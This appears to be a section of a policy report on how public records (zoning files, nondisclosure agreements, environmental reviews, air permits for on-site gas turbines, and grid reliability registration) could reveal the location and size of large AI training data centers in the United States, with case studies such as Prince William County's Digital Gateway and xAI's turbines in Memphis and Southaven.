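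Regulators need legal authority to ask even a neutral question. A state legislature can grant it in one sentence of law, as Texas did for cryptocurrency miners, while FERC would first have to show that the answer affected the grid. Procedure matters too, since a federal survey of miners ended after a 2024 lawsuit over the expedited emergency process used to approve it.

Refusing to connect developers who leave the question blank is a harsher measure, but it applies the same condition to every applicant, and they can meet it by answering. If the government refuses developers who answer "AI training", it denies them power because of an honest answer and has to defend treating some uses of electricity differently from others, as British Columbia did against Conifex.

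Rationing also makes the answers less reliable. A miner in British Columbia has a reason to describe its site as something else, and a data center company may have a reason to emphasize its AI work if more power is available for AI. Under a ban on training, developers would say their sites were for inference. They have less reason to lie when the answer doesn't affect the price or supply of their power, though some will still want to hide their plans from competitors. A government that mainly wants to know where the training sites are would therefore get better information if it kept the question separate from decisions about who gets power.

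## Zoning and environmental review

Utilities treat most of what a developer tells them as confidential, but a county or city usually has to notify the public before it votes on what may be built on a piece of land. A zoning notice is therefore often the first official sign of a data center available to neighbors, journalists or outside agencies. By then, local officials may have known about the project for a year or more under nondisclosure agreements.

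### From application to vote

Zoning divides a county or city into districts and limits what owners may build in each. A developer who wants to build a data center on farmland usually has to ask the local government to rezone the land or grant a special permit.

Virginia has had a lot of practice. Its northern counties have more than 150 very large data centers in operation, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). A judge on the state's Court of Appeals, Raphael (2026), in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley*, describes the four steps of a zoning change there:

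1. The elected board adopts a resolution stating the public purpose of the change.
2. The board refers the proposal to the planning commission.
3. The commission publishes a notice, holds a hearing and makes a recommendation.
4. The board publishes its own notice, holds a second hearing and votes.

Virginia also requires written notice to the owners of affected and adjacent land, to neighboring localities within half a mile, and to military facilities within 3,000 feet. The military notice is a precedent for requiring a county to tell a federal body about nearby construction.

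If the district already allows data centers, there may be no hearing. The developer can build "by right", which means county staff check the plans against the code and the elected board doesn't vote. Loudoun County approved data centers this way for years but has since moved away from automatic approvals, according to Route Fifty's *Virginia built the digital capital of the world. Can governance keep pace?* (2026). The board of neighboring Prince William County voted unanimously in September 2026 to end them, Lewis reported in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*.

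Texas has a bigger gap, because its counties generally have no power to zone. A developer who builds outside city limits may need no zoning approval, although a request for a local tax break can still bring the project before a public meeting.

### What a zoning file reveals

The Digital Gateway, a plan for data centers beside a Civil War battlefield in Prince William County, shows what zoning papers can contain. Three rezonings together covered 1,760 acres and allowed 22.2 million square feet of floor space in up to 37 data centers. Each set maximum building heights. The developers also promised to limit noise at the edge of residential land to 60 decibels by day and 55 at night, except during construction or when emergency generators ran in an outage. County staff still complained that they had not received the buildings' specific footprints.

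Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, which opposed the project, told Northern Virginia Magazine that it would have needed an estimated 3 to 6 GW and that the plans showed 14 substations. The substations are a better indicator of power demand than the acreage. Her estimate works out to 1.7 to 3.4 MW per acre of rezoned land, while the Stargate site in Abilene had 824 MW of IT power on 875 acres in November 2026, or a little under 1 MW per acre. An application for 1,000 acres could therefore mean a site of about 1 GW or more than 3 GW.

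Compass Datacenters and QTS, which build data centers and rent them out, applied under the names H&H Capital Acquisitions, GW Acquisition Co. and GW Acquisition Co. I. Tracing those names would have identified the builders, but the tenants would decide whether to train AI models there.

### The advertisement that did not run

Someone following the county's business would have known about the Digital Gateway two and a half years before the county board voted on the rezonings in December 2023. The planning office accepted an application to change the county's long-term plan for the area in June 2021, and the board adopted the change in November 2022.

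The problem was with the final notice. State law required two newspaper advertisements at least six days apart, and the county's ordinance required the hearing to be at least five days after the second. The county planned to advertise in The Washington Post on 28 November and 5 December for a hearing on 12 December. Its clerk emailed the advertisement on 20 November, and the newspaper asked for confirmation by the next afternoon. The clerk didn't reply, so the advertisement didn't run on 28 November.

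The board kept the hearing date and advertised on 2, 5 and 9 December instead. The first two advertisements were only three days apart, and the third ran only three days before the hearing. All three directed readers to the clerk's office for the proposed ordinances, but these did not arrive there until 7 December, and someone who asked to see them on 4 December could not.

At the start of the hearing, Supervisor Robert Weir moved to postpone it until the county had given proper notice, but the board rejected the motion five to three. The board then heard more than 17 hours of public comment. Its staff and the planning commission had both recommended against the rezonings, but the board approved them four to three, with one abstention, 27 hours after the meeting began.

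Residents sued within the 30 days that Virginia allows. A county judge voided the rezonings in August 2025, and the Court of Appeals unanimously upheld that decision on 31 March 2026. The county and the developers had argued that the plaintiffs knew about the hearing and that three of them had spoken at it. In the appellate opinion, Judge Raphael rejected this defense because the duty to advertise protects the whole public, including people who never heard about the meeting. He acknowledged that missing a deadline by even one day makes the ordinance invalid.

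The county board and Compass dropped out of the case in April. QTS asked the Virginia Supreme Court to hear it but withdrew on 2 July and ended the project, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026). The 2022 change to the county's long-term plan still stands but does not by itself allow anyone to build.

The county's mistake lost the developers approval for a project that QTS valued at tens of billions of dollars, so developers in Virginia now have a strong reason to check that the county has placed its advertisements correctly. But the rule is strict only about procedure. The county would have complied by running the same advertisements on the right days and having the ordinances ready, without disclosing anything about tenants or chips. Enforcement also depended on residents who had the money and determination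 to sue within a month.

### Nondisclosure agreements

Developers often ask local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) long before any notice appears in a newspaper. To find out how common these agreements are in Virginia, Eric Bonds, a sociologist, and Viktor Newby, a student, sent public records requests to every locality with an existing or proposed data center. According to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*, 25 of the 31 localities, or 81 percent, had at least one NDA with a data center company.

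The survey counted localities rather than projects, so it doesn't show what share of sites began in secret. It may also overstate the number of localities with NDAs about data centers, because some of Amazon's agreements may have concerned warehouses, as Uphaus notes in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*. Uphaus writes that early in the research, around Fredericksburg, the agreements often covered a project's size and its demand for energy and water. Caroline County released one NDA with the company's name blacked out, and Culpeper County had signed one with a party identified only as "The Company".

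Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) describes a deal negotiated under NDAs for a site in Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people. The developer, Applied Digital, signed NDAs with members of the state's economic development agency in December 2024. A local development board signed one in January 2026 and approved the deal on 23 April at a public meeting with little discussion. The state announced the deal in May. The first phase is 300 MW, and the site could start operating in mid-2027. Some state officials therefore knew about the project about 30 months before that date, and the public about 14. Residents who asked about rumors of the project got no answers.

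Through records requests, reporters found at least 54 nondisclosure agreements that Louisiana elected officials had signed since early 2024, though not all concerned data centers.

The secrecy in Boyce kept information from the public but not from the government. An AI authority with a legal right to question economic development agencies would have learned of the site more than a year before anyone reading public notices. It could also learn of projects before developers choose a site, because these agencies hear from companies that are still comparing states.

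Susan Bourgeois, who heads the Louisiana agency, defends NDAs by saying that companies would not share their plans without them. Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, would like to do without them because they feel "sneaky" to people, but says securities law gets in the way. News of a new campus could affect the company's share price, and an NDA protects officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules. That is a good reason not to tell only a few people, but a weaker reason to delay telling everyone, because insider trading rules no longer apply to a fact once it is public.

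Nearby West Feliciana Parish, by contrast, signed no NDAs for a $10 billion data center and posted the water, power and land agreements on its website. The parish president, Kenny Havard, sees a need for NDAs only when a company shares proprietary information. The case shows that a very large project can go ahead with this openness, though not that every developer would accept it.

People can sometimes use public records laws to get information that officials withhold, though the process can be slow. The Western Virginia Water Authority approved two agreements to supply a planned Google site in September 2025. When the Roanoke Rambler, a local news outlet, requested the agreements, the authority blacked out how much water the site would use, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026). The authority released the figures after months of dispute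 and thousands of dollars in legal bills, according to the Virginia Coalition for Open Government.

Some companies have begun to see the agreements as a liability. Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it would stop using them with local governments where it builds data centers. Bisnow describes it as the first major technology firm to do so.

### State limits on secrecy

Legislators in more than a dozen states have proposed banning or limiting these NDAs, but business groups have resisted. Only Delaware's legislature had passed such a measure by 21 August 2026, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). The table draws mainly on *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (North Dakota Legislature, 2026), a review for legislators. The New Jersey entry comes from *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center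 approvals* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026).

| State | What the measure would do, or does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware | Bar state and local agencies from NDAs that hide plans for data centers of 100 MW or more | Passed in June 2026, awaiting the governor's signature in July |
| Florida | Ends the second year of confidentiality for data center plans | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Michigan | Bar public officials from NDAs with data centers, with a fine of up to $1,000 | In committee in July 2026 |
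| New Jersey | Bar NDAs that keep data center plans out of public review | Passed by the Senate in October 2026 |
| Ohio | Bar local officials from such NDAs, void any they sign, and impose a fine of up to $1,000 | In committee in July 2026 |
| Pennsylvania | Make a ban on NDAs part of the terms of a data center tax exemption | In a Senate committee in July 2026 |

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, did not wait for the bill and banned NDAs on data center projects in August for the agencies he oversees.

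An earlier version of Florida's data center law, Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026), would have barred agencies from agreeing to hide information about a potential data center. The final text, Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026), omits that ban. A company can still ask an economic development agency to keep its plans secret for 12 months, but data centers can no longer get an extension to 24 months.

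Of the penalties in the table, Ohio's is the most useful for disclosure, because an official whose agreement is void can speak freely.

Even a complete ban only allows officials to talk, without requiring them to. Oklahoma's legislature took a more direct approach in 2026 with House Bill 2992, which requires large-load customers (those of 75 MW or more) that buy land to tell the state utility regulator, the county commissioners and the neighbors within 60 days. This would give a state agency notice very early, possibly before the developer has applied for zoning.

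It would be easy to avoid, though. A developer who holds only an option on a site hasn't bought land, and a land company that buys a site before looking for a data center might not yet count as a large-load customer.

### When federal environmental review applies

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own major decisions before they make them. It doesn't regulate private builders directly. A data center comes under NEPA only if it needs something from the federal government, such as:

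- the use of federal land
- a grant or loan that gives an agency substantial control over the project
- a permit, for example from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill wetlands.

If a decision is likely to have significant environmental effects, the agency writes a full environmental impact statement. Otherwise it may write a shorter assessment, or skip both if the decision belongs to a category that usually has little effect (a "categorical exclusion").

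A gigawatt data center on private farmland, buying power from a private utility, may need none of these. State and local governments issue its zoning approval, building permits and usually its air permits, and their decisions don't trigger NEPA. Small wetland fills can often go ahead under general permits, which the Corps reviews once for the whole country instead of site by site.

The Supreme Court narrowed these reviews further in May 2025. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a proposed 88-mile railroad to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the federal railroad regulator for not studying the effects of more drilling at one end of the route and more refining at the other. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. The Court held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should defer substantially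 to the agency on the scope of its study. By the same logic, the Corps could probably review the wetlands under a data center without studying a separate power plant built to supply it.

Two months later, Executive Order 14318 aimed to reduce the number of reviews as well. It directed agencies to look for categorical exclusions they could use for data centers that add more than 100 MW of load, and for the power lines and other infrastructure those data centers need. It also directed the Army to consider a new general permit for these projects. Agencies must presume that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA. Under that presumption, a developer could receive almost $16 billion in aid for a site that cost about $32 billion, like Abilene, without triggering NEPA.

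These changes lose fairly little information for someone looking for training sites. NEPA already didn't cover most private sites, and its studies are about land, water and air. The order's optional public list of projects might make up for part of the loss.

### State reviews that reach private land

Some states have laws similar to NEPA that also apply when a state or local agency approves a private project. Under the California Environmental Quality Act, a city with discretion to refuse a data center must consider its environmental effects before approving it. If the effects may be significant, the city publishes a detailed report and takes public comments. The report must describe the project and consider its energy use. Cities also send many of their environmental review documents to a state clearinghouse with a searchable public website.

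Projects that developers can build by right usually avoid both zoning hearings and environmental review, because the city has no discretion to refuse them. On 21 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven more laws on data centers, which include additional environmental review and duties to disclose water use (Maxwell 2026, *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*).

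Minnesota announces its reviews in a weekly state bulletin, so an agency looking for large sites would not have to follow every city council. But a city may review a whole area at once, using scenarios for what developers might build there, and later approve a project that fits the scenarios without another review. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy has sued several cities over such reviews, arguing that the reviews were too vague about the data centers they would allow. FOX 9's *Minnesota data centers* indicates that Google's role in a controversial project in Hermantown, outside Duluth, became public late.

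The cities' approach has some merit. Noise, traffic and water use depend on the size and design of the buildings, and a city can study the largest project it would allow without knowing the company's name. Residents reply that they can't judge a promise without knowing who is making it. The law concerns environmental effects, and a review can cover those fully without naming the company, even though the name is among the most important facts for an AI authority.

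Florida now covers some private sites through water permits. Under the 2026 law, a data center of 50 MW or more cannot get a water permit without a hearing. If it requests at least 100,000 gallons a day, its application must list all its sources and amounts of water. This is useful for sites with evaporative cooling, but Ann Wheeler, who chaired the county board that approved the Digital Gateway, said that project would have been air-cooled and needed little water.

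### Ballot measures and proposals to halt construction

Public notice gives opponents time to organize, and in 2026 they began to win votes on general rules as well as fights over single sites. By CNBC's count, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centers on 3 November. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, and its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The news outlet Capital B found that opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Supporters of data centers usually point to jobs and tax revenue. Prince William County's 2027 budget projects about $550 million from taxes on data centers, up from about $65 million in the 2020 budget.

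State governments have considered pauses too. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would halt state permits for data centers above 20 MW for one year. It would also require a statewide study of the centers' environmental effects and require developers to hold a local hearing on 30 days' notice and disclose their energy and water use. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a separate one-year pause for sites above 50 MW. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium, partly out of concern for a data center planned in a community that had lost its mill.

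These pauses are mostly about local harms and electricity bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill to halt construction of AI data centers until there are national laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. Supporters argue that companies are building faster than Congress can write rules. Opponents say a halt would lead to job losses and let China catch up.

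A construction halt would also leave developers free to train larger models at existing sites. It would slow the leading developers only as much as they need new buildings, and it would give the government no information about what happens at existing sites unless Congress also required reporting.

Local restrictions may also push construction toward places where the public learns less about it. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group told Northern Virginia Magazine that investment is shifting toward Texas and the Midwest because of local opposition and limited power supply. If a developer moves a project from a Virginia county that requires two hearings to unzoned land in Texas, most of the public records that the county's process would have produced are never created.

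### Why the file is silent about computing

An AI authority could collect zoning and environmental records without a new law, since most are public. The United States has about 3,000 counties and more than 19,000 cities and other municipalities, but a search could focus on places near high-voltage lines and look for applications with several substations or hundreds of backup generators. This search might find a site like the Digital Gateway years before it opened. It would have found the Boyce site only at the April vote, and it could miss a by-right site until construction began.

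The zoning authority would have to ask the developer what the site was for. American zoning law generally regulates how people use land rather than who they are. A county can ask how tall a data center will be and how much noise it will make, because those things affect the neighbors. Whether the chips are used to train a model or to answer customers' questions makes little difference to them, and both activities normally count as the same use. An operator can therefore switch a finished building from one to the other without another rezoning or public notice.

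## Sites that generate their own power

A data center that makes its own electricity may ask the utility for far less power than it will use, or for none at all. How complete the grid-connection records are depends on the site's link to the grid. In co-location, a data center shares an existing power plant's grid connection. Other developers build new generators beside the data center and keep a grid connection for backup or extra power. A fully isolated site has its own plant and no grid connection.

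Early in 2026 Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted 46 American data centers that planned to build their own power plants. Their combined capacity was about 56 GW, roughly 30 percent of all planned data center capacity. Cleanview worked from public documents such as permit applications and company announcements, so its total includes projects that developers may never build. Some of these sites also want a grid connection later, so grid operators will still learn about some of the 56 GW.

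| Arrangement | What grid authorities still receive | What other authorities still receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-location with an existing plant | A filing from the plant's owner or the data center, at least in PJM and Texas | Zoning papers where the county zones, and an air permit application for any large set of backup generators |
| New on-site power with a grid connection | An interconnection request | The same, plus an air permit application for the plant if it burns fuel |
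| Full isolation | Usually nothing, or a registration with the state commission | The same as for on-site power with a grid connection |

### Co-location in PJM

Developers turned to co-location in PJM because new connections there were slow. But PJM's rules did not specify how to set it up or what the data center owed for using the grid. On 18 December 2025, FERC found the rules unreasonable and ordered PJM to rewrite them.

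One of the old rules let a customer's supplier subtract on-site generation from the customer's demand. A 1,000 MW data center powered entirely by an on-site plant could therefore count as zero demand. BCLP's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains that the rule was meant for small cases such as rooftop solar. FERC told PJM to cap the megawatts of demand that a supplier can offset this way at one location.

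The power plant's owner must now name a customer that will take transmission service on the data center's behalf, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*. That customer has three options. It can choose ordinary service for the site's full demand, with temporary service that PJM can interrupt until the necessary grid upgrades are finished. It can reserve a fixed amount, so a 1,000 MW data center beside a 900 MW plant might reserve 100 MW and could not draw more from the grid. Or it can take grid power only when some is available. For either of the last two options, the site needs its own meter, separate from the plant's, and equipment that limits what it draws.

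For finding AI sites, the way PJM bills co-located sites matters more than any of these options. Every co-located site must pay for two services that keep the grid stable, and BCLP notes that the charge depends on the site's whole demand, even if the site draws nothing from the grid. PJM needs to know that demand to calculate the bill, so its records should show the full demand of a gigawatt site.

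The transmission customer named in the file may not be the data center. It can be a utility or a power marketer, and state law decides whether it can be the data center itself. FERC also declined to decide who has authority over connecting retail customers in these arrangements. It was still settling details in June 2026, when it answered requests for rehearing and ordered more changes to PJM's tariff (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions*, 2026).

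### Texas rule 25.205

Texas requires approval as well as notice. Under Senate Bill 6, the owner of an existing power plant must notify ERCOT before the plant starts supplying a new large load at the same site. The Public Utility Commission of Texas set out the procedure in Rule 25.205, which the Texas Register (2026) published in April. ERCOT has 120 days to study the arrangement, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, attach conditions or refuse. The applicant must identify the utilities that serve the plant and the data center in the application and send each utility a copy. The utilities can object until ten days after ERCOT files its study.

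In the first approval, on 23 April 2026, the commissioners voted 5–0 to let a data center draw power directly from an existing wind farm (Webb 2026, *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*). In July they approved a 260 MW AI data center at a 265.5 MW wind farm where the developer already planned another data center. The two would need about 525 MW, twice what the wind farm can produce. According to Construction Dive, the developer argued that the second data center should therefore have to meet looser requirements for cutting its demand in an emergency. The commission disagreed and required it to be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) concludes more generally that the size of the neighboring plant does not limit how much demand a data center can be required to cut.

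In these cases a state agency learned a site's size, location and power source, and in July it also learned of the site's use for AI. But the rule covers only plants that were already registered as stand-alone generators on 1 September 2025. The statute also exempts a plant whose registration included a large customer when the plant began operating, according to Counsel Stack's *Co-Location of Large Load Customer with Existing Generation Resource*. The rule does not cover a developer who builds a gas plant and a data center together.

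That developer may instead use what ERCOT calls a private use network, in which one owner controls the generators, the data center and the wires between them, and connects to the grid at a single point. *Texas And ERCOT*, a guide for developers (Colwell, 2026), says this requires notice to ERCOT and proof of single ownership but no certificate from the commission. ERCOT also asks about on-site generation in its survey of large loads. A rule could miss these sites if its threshold counts only the power they take from the grid. A gigawatt site that wanted 50 MW of backup would then fall below a 75 MW cut-off.

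### Full isolation and the DATA Act

The American Public Power Association notes that a site with no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's interconnection process, though it may still have to register with the Texas commission. Elsewhere the main obstacle is often the local utility's exclusive right to sell electricity. A company that builds a plant to supply someone else's data center may be breaking state law even if the plant isn't connected to the grid.

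Some states have begun to make exceptions. New Hampshire passed a law in 2025 that frees off-grid electricity providers from most state utility regulation. West Virginia passed one the same year for data centers supplied by their own local power networks. Developers there apply to the state's commerce department for certification, which gives one state agency notice of their projects. But the law also stops counties and cities from applying their zoning rules to certified projects.

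Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the *Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives Act of 2026*, or DATA Act, in January 2026, and Representative Nick Begich of Alaska introduced a House version in April. The bill would create a "consumer-regulated electric utility", a new power system that serves only new customers and is physically separate from the grid, with no grid backup. The utility would be exempt from the Federal Power Act, including the duties to register with NERC and follow its reliability standards. It would lose the exemption immediately if it connected to the grid.

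The bill's exemption covers all federal rules on matters under FERC or the Secretary of Energy. A company could argue that this includes the Energy Department's surveys. If that argument succeeded, the federal government would lose its power to collect information as well as to regulate. The bill does not change EPA's authority or state law, so air permits would still be required.

Senator Tom Cotton's office argues that isolated power systems would let AI grow without raising other people's bills. Fifteen conservative and libertarian groups made a similar case in a letter described in Energy Central's *Coalition Letter in Support of Removing Federal Barriers to Off-Grid Power*, and said data centers need a way to get power without asking permission. The groups are right that most federal power rules exist to protect other users of a shared grid. If an isolated plant fails, only its own customers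 lose power.

But an isolated plant also affects people who aren't its customers. It competes with other power plants for gas and turbines, and its neighbors breathe its emissions. Colwell presents Senate Bill 6 as an alternative that fits regulation to the risks instead of removing it. An AI authority would have a narrower objection to the federal bill, which doesn't require these systems to report their location and capacity. Congress could exempt them from rate regulation and reliability standards and still require those reports, which would cost them almost nothing.

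### How air permits work

Anyone who burns gas or diesel on a large scale normally needs an air permit, whether or not the generators are connected to the grid. Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan for meeting federal air quality standards. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, explains that the plan must be at least as strict as the federal template and becomes enforceable under federal law once EPA approves it.

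The strictest process applies to major sources. In areas with acceptable air quality, a new plant generally counts as major if it could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. The threshold is 100 tons for certain types of plant, and lower thresholds apply where air quality is already poor. Regulators assume the equipment runs at full power all year unless the permit restricts it. The developer must have the permit before construction starts, and the public normally gets at least 30 days to comment. Smaller sources need a simpler state permit, sometimes with less public notice, and developers often accept limits on running hours to qualify for one.

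Gas turbines cross these thresholds at a fairly small combined capacity. People suing over a group of 27 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, estimate that the group, which totals 495 MW, could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. At that rate, about 3.4 tons per megawatt, 73 MW of turbines would reach 250 tons. A gigawatt plant with pollution controls that removed 90 percent would still emit about 340 tons.

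An application usually gives the location, the number and type of generators, their fuel and their maximum output. The plant can make more power than the data center will use. Colwell puts the spare capacity at isolated sites at 15 to 30 percent, so a 1.2 GW plant would suit a site with a peak demand of roughly 920 to 1,040 MW. The Clean Air Act doesn't let applicants keep emissions data secret, but they can withhold other details as trade secrets. In 2025 West Virginia accepted a heavily redacted application from Fundamental Data for a gas plant in Tucker County that was meant to supply a data center.

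Air permits also cover many sites that buy all their power from the grid, because their backup generators burn diesel. If a site applied for 238 generators of 3 MW each, an official could infer that it needed up to about 700 MW of backup. A training site may use more power than that, because its operator can restart an interrupted job from a saved copy and might not back up every chip.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

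xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, opened its first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, before the local grid could fully supply it. That November the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that generates the city's power, approved 150 MW for the site. xAI also brought in gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes them, says there were at least 35 and that none had the necessary permits, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The center estimated their capacity at about 420 MW, so someone who relied on the grid approval would have missed most of the site's possible power supply.

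Local officials treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without a permit. In July 2025 they issued a permit for 15 turbines with a total capacity of 247 MW.

xAI then repeated the method on a larger scale for Colossus 2. The data center is in Memphis, but its turbines are just across the state line in Southaven. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it needed no air permit because the turbines were "mobile", since they sat on trailers, and "temporary", since each would stay less than 12 months. Each one weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

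xAI started with 18 turbines in August 2025. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) reported that the company had 46 by May 2026 and 69 by the end of July. xAI did not tell the state before adding turbines, and the regulator said in May that the company did not have to. The 69 turbines could produce almost 1.3 GW if their average size matched that of the first 27. The regulator's reading of the law would therefore let a company assemble a gigawatt power plant in a year without notifying the state.

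xAI did apply for a permit for the permanent plant. Mississippi's permit board voted unanimously in March 2026 to allow 41 turbines with a capacity of 1.2 GW, but about 20 turbines were already powering Colossus 2 by then, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. Supply problems delayed the permanent turbines. On 30 July the regulator agreed to a schedule that lets 13 of the temporary ones run past their 12-month limit, three of them by up to five months. The last of the 69 must stop by 14 July 2027.

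The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026 over the first 27 turbines. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and end it, citing national security. Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could take part but could not dismiss the suit by itself, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October she refused xAI's request to dismiss it. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that she found the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but that the court did not have to follow that view. She wrote that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules in Mississippi's plan.

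Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, and courts in other states don't have to agree with her. But EPA moved in the same direction in January 2026, when it ruled that such turbines need permits before they run, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*.

The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation that lasted a year would cost up to about $45 million, which a company might pay to open a gigawatt site sooner. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year, enough to give a company a reason to wait for a permit.

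### Can an air permit replace an interconnection request?

One clear advantage of an air permit application over an interconnection request is that the public can usually read it. Air permitting also covers sites that are not connected to the grid. If the developer of a new gas plant waits for permission, the application gives notice before construction of the plant begins, though perhaps not before work on the data center.

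The Southaven case shows how officials could fail to match a power plant's permit application to the data center it supplies. MZX Tech applied for the permit, for a site in Mississippi, so an official had to connect the application to xAI and to a building in another state. The application gave notice of the permanent plant but not of the turbines that first powered Colossus 2.

Air permits also miss power that involves no new burning. An existing gas or nuclear plant can begin supplying a data center next door without changing its emissions. Officials learned of the two data centers at the Texas wind farm through Rule 25.205, since those sites would need air permits only for backup generators, if they have any. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it and emit so little nitrogen oxide that they may need only a minor permit or none. A new nuclear reactor needs no air permit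 for its main output, but it needs a federal license, which takes years and leaves a long public record.

The rules as written leave their largest gap for solar power. An isolated gigawatt site that ran on solar panels and batteries, in a Texas county without zoning, might only have to file a registration with the state commission. But it would need about 40 square miles of panels, which would be visible in satellite images long before the site opened.

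## Reports required after a site is connected

Zoning papers, permits and interconnection requests describe what a developer plans to build. Once a site opens, an authority can learn what is there and whether it has changed only if someone is required to keep reporting. American rules on such reporting are changing quickly because large groups of data centers in Virginia have disconnected from the grid without warning. Statistical agencies in the United States and the European Union have also tried to collect figures from operating sites, with mixed results.

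### Who enforces reliability rules

In 2006 FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. According to FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), a NERC standard becomes mandatory in the United States once FERC approves it, and either FERC or NERC can then enforce it.

This power extends to Texas, which is mostly outside FERC's ordinary authority over transmission. Texas RE (2026), the regional body that works for NERC there, quotes a federal regulation that requires every "user, owner and operator" of the high-voltage grid outside Alaska and Hawaii to register as NERC's rules prescribe. A data center that takes power from the grid is a user. But NERC's rules had no category for data centers, so, as PJM explained in August 2026, they were neither registered with NERC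 nor subject to its standards.

### How 1,500 MW disappeared in Virginia

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Automatic switches at each end of the line tried three times to restore it, but each attempt failed because the fault was permanent. NERC's *Incident Review* counts six faults in 82 seconds. The grid's protective equipment cleared each one within 66 milliseconds, as it should, but nearby voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

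Data centers ride out such dips by switching to batteries, and many return to the grid almost at once. Some also count the dips, and after three within a minute they typically move to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centers.

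NERC judged that neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a dangerous level, though operators had to bring the voltage down. It was mainly concerned that nobody running the grid had anticipated the loss. The data centers' own settings had disconnected them, not utility equipment, and investigators learned about the counting scheme by talking to the owners afterwards. NERC's review ended with a list of unresolved questions, including whether large loads should have to register.

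Another 1,500 MW dropped off in the same area in February 2025. Then, on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure on a single line led to the largest such event in PJM's history. Data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power, which raised the voltage on the grid and caused a second group to disconnect from it. PJM's total demand fell almost 4 percent, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes.

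The Texas grid is less able to withstand such an event because it is smaller and separate. ERCOT's *Large Load Survey and Request for Information of Voltage Ride-Through Capabilities* (2025) estimated that, under some conditions, the grid could safely lose at most about 2,600 MW of demand at once. Three one-gigawatt sites with the same settings could exceed that limit if they disconnected together.

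### From advice to registration

NERC's first measures did not bind data centers. In 2025 it sent utilities and grid operators a Level 2 alert, which recommends actions. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP November 2025 Update Letter* (2025) said recipients had to answer NERC's questions by 28 January 2026. The answers showed that most recipients lacked adequate procedures for connecting and studying large computing sites.

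NERC followed with a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, on 4 May 2026. Recipients had to acknowledge it within a week and report on their progress by 3 August. But NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) states that they would face no penalty for failing to take the "essential actions" themselves. The compulsory questions were mostly multiple choice and were about the recipients' own practices, such as how much work each action would involve. NERC planned to give FERC only an anonymized summary, so the alert did not give the federal government a list of sites.

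A separate May 2026 guideline recommended ways to collect data, study new sites and plan for enough power. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, temporary measure while NERC updated its standards.

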